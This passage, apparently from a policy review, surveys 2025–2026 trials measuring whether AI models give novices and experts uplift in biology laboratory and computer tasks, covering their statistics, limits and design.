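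Automated tests could check such opinions, but they have limits too. In a test of biological sequence design that Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). A well-funded weapons programme could use far more of both, so the score may understate what the model can do.

Independent review of the CB-2 decision would also help. METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research. Anthropic reported no comparable outside review of its CB-2 decision before release, even though it said it held the judgment "with some uncertainty".

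## What laboratory and novice trials add, December 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic's virology trial ended when participants submitted their written protocols. Testing whether a better protocol leads to better laboratory work is much harder, and until the end of 2025 there was little public evidence on it apart from Anthropic's eight-person study of 2024. Most of the later studies recruited novices, so they bear more directly on CB-1 than on what experts can do, but some of them tested laboratory work, which the virology trial did not.

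### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had no laboratory experience. Five worked with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five with the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same common, harmless three-day procedure.

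Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished. A chemical test of the final product confirmed success for three people with o1 and two without.

These differences could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten participants were going to succeed on the first attempt whatever tools they had, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may be why the control group did so well.

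The observations were more informative than the scores. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final version, with o1, seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on how a model changes what people do, and should give up on formal significance tests because people vary too much and the studies will be too small. That is good advice for a developer designing safeguards, but less useful for a release decision that depends on a threshold.

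### The Active Site trial

A much larger trial followed in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was run for Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and 76 to a control group.

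Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The model-assisted group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

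The five tasks used low-risk materials and resembled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
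| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible both with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and with models more than doubling them. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

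After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes both no benefit and a doubling of the chance of success. The analysis gave an 85.5% probability of some benefit and makes an effect much above 2.6 unlikely.

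The trial had too little statistical power to settle whether model assistance helped. Its designers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model-assisted group to complete the core tasks. Success was rarer than they expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were some signs that the models helped people make progress, short of completing the tasks. The model-assisted group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

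Neither 0.79 nor 1.42 is comparable to the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, because Active Site compared rates of success and Anthropic compared average marks.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model-assisted group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of a model-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

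### Larger gains on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect among 57 novices who worked only on computers. The novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They could use several models, including some from the Active Site trial.

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The whole interval is far above 1, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

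The exception was a long virology task, the one most like Anthropic's trial. The control group averaged 0.582 on it and the model-assisted group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't raise scores because participants were given the published paper behind the task and didn't have to find it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of a model's value on such tasks comes from finding the right source.

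Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for novices using models. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, novices using models scored 28%, slightly above the experts' 22%. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on that test on their own. Novices using models beat the models alone on one general set of very hard questions, but a few participants had found those questions online.

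An uplift trial measures a person and a model together. If people ask poor questions or reject good answers, the trial understates what a more skilful user could get from the same model. This is a problem of elicitation, or getting the best performance from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Anthropic's later virology trial found less of a gap between the model alone and people using it. Mythos Preview alone wrote protocols about as good as those biologists wrote with it.

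*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets the two novice studies as evidence that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is reasonable, but the studies differ in more than setting. Participants in the computer study could score by answering a single question correctly, while those in the laboratory study had to get a long series of steps right. The laboratory tasks also included substantial computer work, and much of what went wrong in that study happened before participants began any hands-on work.

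### Bad plans and unpractised hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published the reanalysis in November. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to work out a plan on the computer before carrying it out.

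The original analysis counted 56 people in the model-assisted group as having planned correctly because they had asked for the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for incorrect materials and used them in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues examined each person's last attempt and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

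The 77 people in the model-assisted group therefore divide as follows:

| Outcome of the DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Followed a plan that could not have worked | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original count implied 12 of 56, or 21%. The 41% may overstate the group's practical skill, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, more people failed with an unworkable plan than with a workable one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

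Bad advice therefore explains part of the null result. The size of that part depends on the control group, whose members could also find bad advice online or misunderstand good advice. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis shows that this measure can be misleading.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible for the planning stage, but even with correct advice, novices would still have to do the practical work, and 17 of the 29 people with workable plans failed at it.

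Researchers disagree about how much that practical work protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure may take years of experience. They think biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard, because many students and amateurs acquire the basic skills.

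The Active Site trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few novices could complete the core tasks in sequence within eight weeks. Many of the students Jia and colleagues have in mind also learn in schools or organised programmes, where someone can point out their mistakes.

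### From novices to experts

A null result among novices is weak evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may get more from a model because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Experts also have many of the manual skills that novices lack, so a better plan could make more difference to their results. But they need less help with the basics. None of these studies laboratory-tested protocols that experts had written with a model, so they do not show whether the higher scores in the Opus 4.5 trial would have led to more successful laboratory work.

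The term "novice" has no settled meaning. Active Site allowed up to two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which most beginners in biology would not have. Without a common definition, it is hard to tell whether two trials have conflicting findings about the models or only studied different kinds of people.

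Trials with experts would be harder to run because, as one of the Active Site trial's authors notes in a piece for METR (2026), experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Asking experts to predict the outcome is a poor substitute, since the virologists' forecasts for Active Site were badly wrong. Those errors are a reason for caution about thresholds based on expert consultation, as Anthropic's revised limit of 1.8 critical failures partly is. But the forecasts were about novices, and virologists may be better at judging the work of other virologists.

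### Designing better trials

Critics usually say that uplift trials are too small, too slow and too secretive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and identified nine recurring problems, from recruiting participants to keeping the model the same throughout. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, while Anthropic's virology trials had 10 to 12 people using each model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, recommends that researchers state what a study is and is not large enough to detect.

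Active Site's trial was large, but too few participants finished for size alone to make it informative. Scoring each step separately helps because it yields information about people who fail to finish. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend letting participants start each step even if they failed the one before. That would show which steps a model helps with, but it would no longer measure whether anyone could complete the whole procedure.

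The slow pace of these trials is harder to fix. According to METR, developers launched four frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and by the time the results appeared Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended testing fixed versions of models, which makes results easier to interpret but guarantees that they describe an older model. The METR author proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests for each release in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. He says the proposal works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

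It is also becoming harder to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. Either would improve the control group's results and reduce the measured uplift. Active Site blocked AI tools during sessions, and only four of its 76 control participants reported using them occasionally for study help. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

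Trials in this field vary in how independent they are of AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Developers have better access to models without safeguards, but they also have an interest in the result. One remedy is to set the criteria in advance and publish them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, for a study at Amazon in which specialists graded non-experts' plans without knowing who had used a model. They confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons.

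Their design also separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. Anthropic's virology trial measured only the first. The second may matter more for a state programme, which is likely to have plans already.

Anthropic's virology trial had a control group and thresholds set in advance, so it avoids the criticism that Gupta and colleagues make of earlier assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Secrecy is a fairer complaint. Paskov and colleagues name Anthropic as an example of a developer whose published results omit key details of method for safety reasons, and three of the 16 studies they discussed were never expected to be made public. Active Site, by contrast, published its group sizes, assignment procedure, blinding, success rates and statistical plan after an advisory board considered the risks and authorised publication. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees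 suggested common information-security rules that would let researchers share material that has to stay confidential with each other without making it public.
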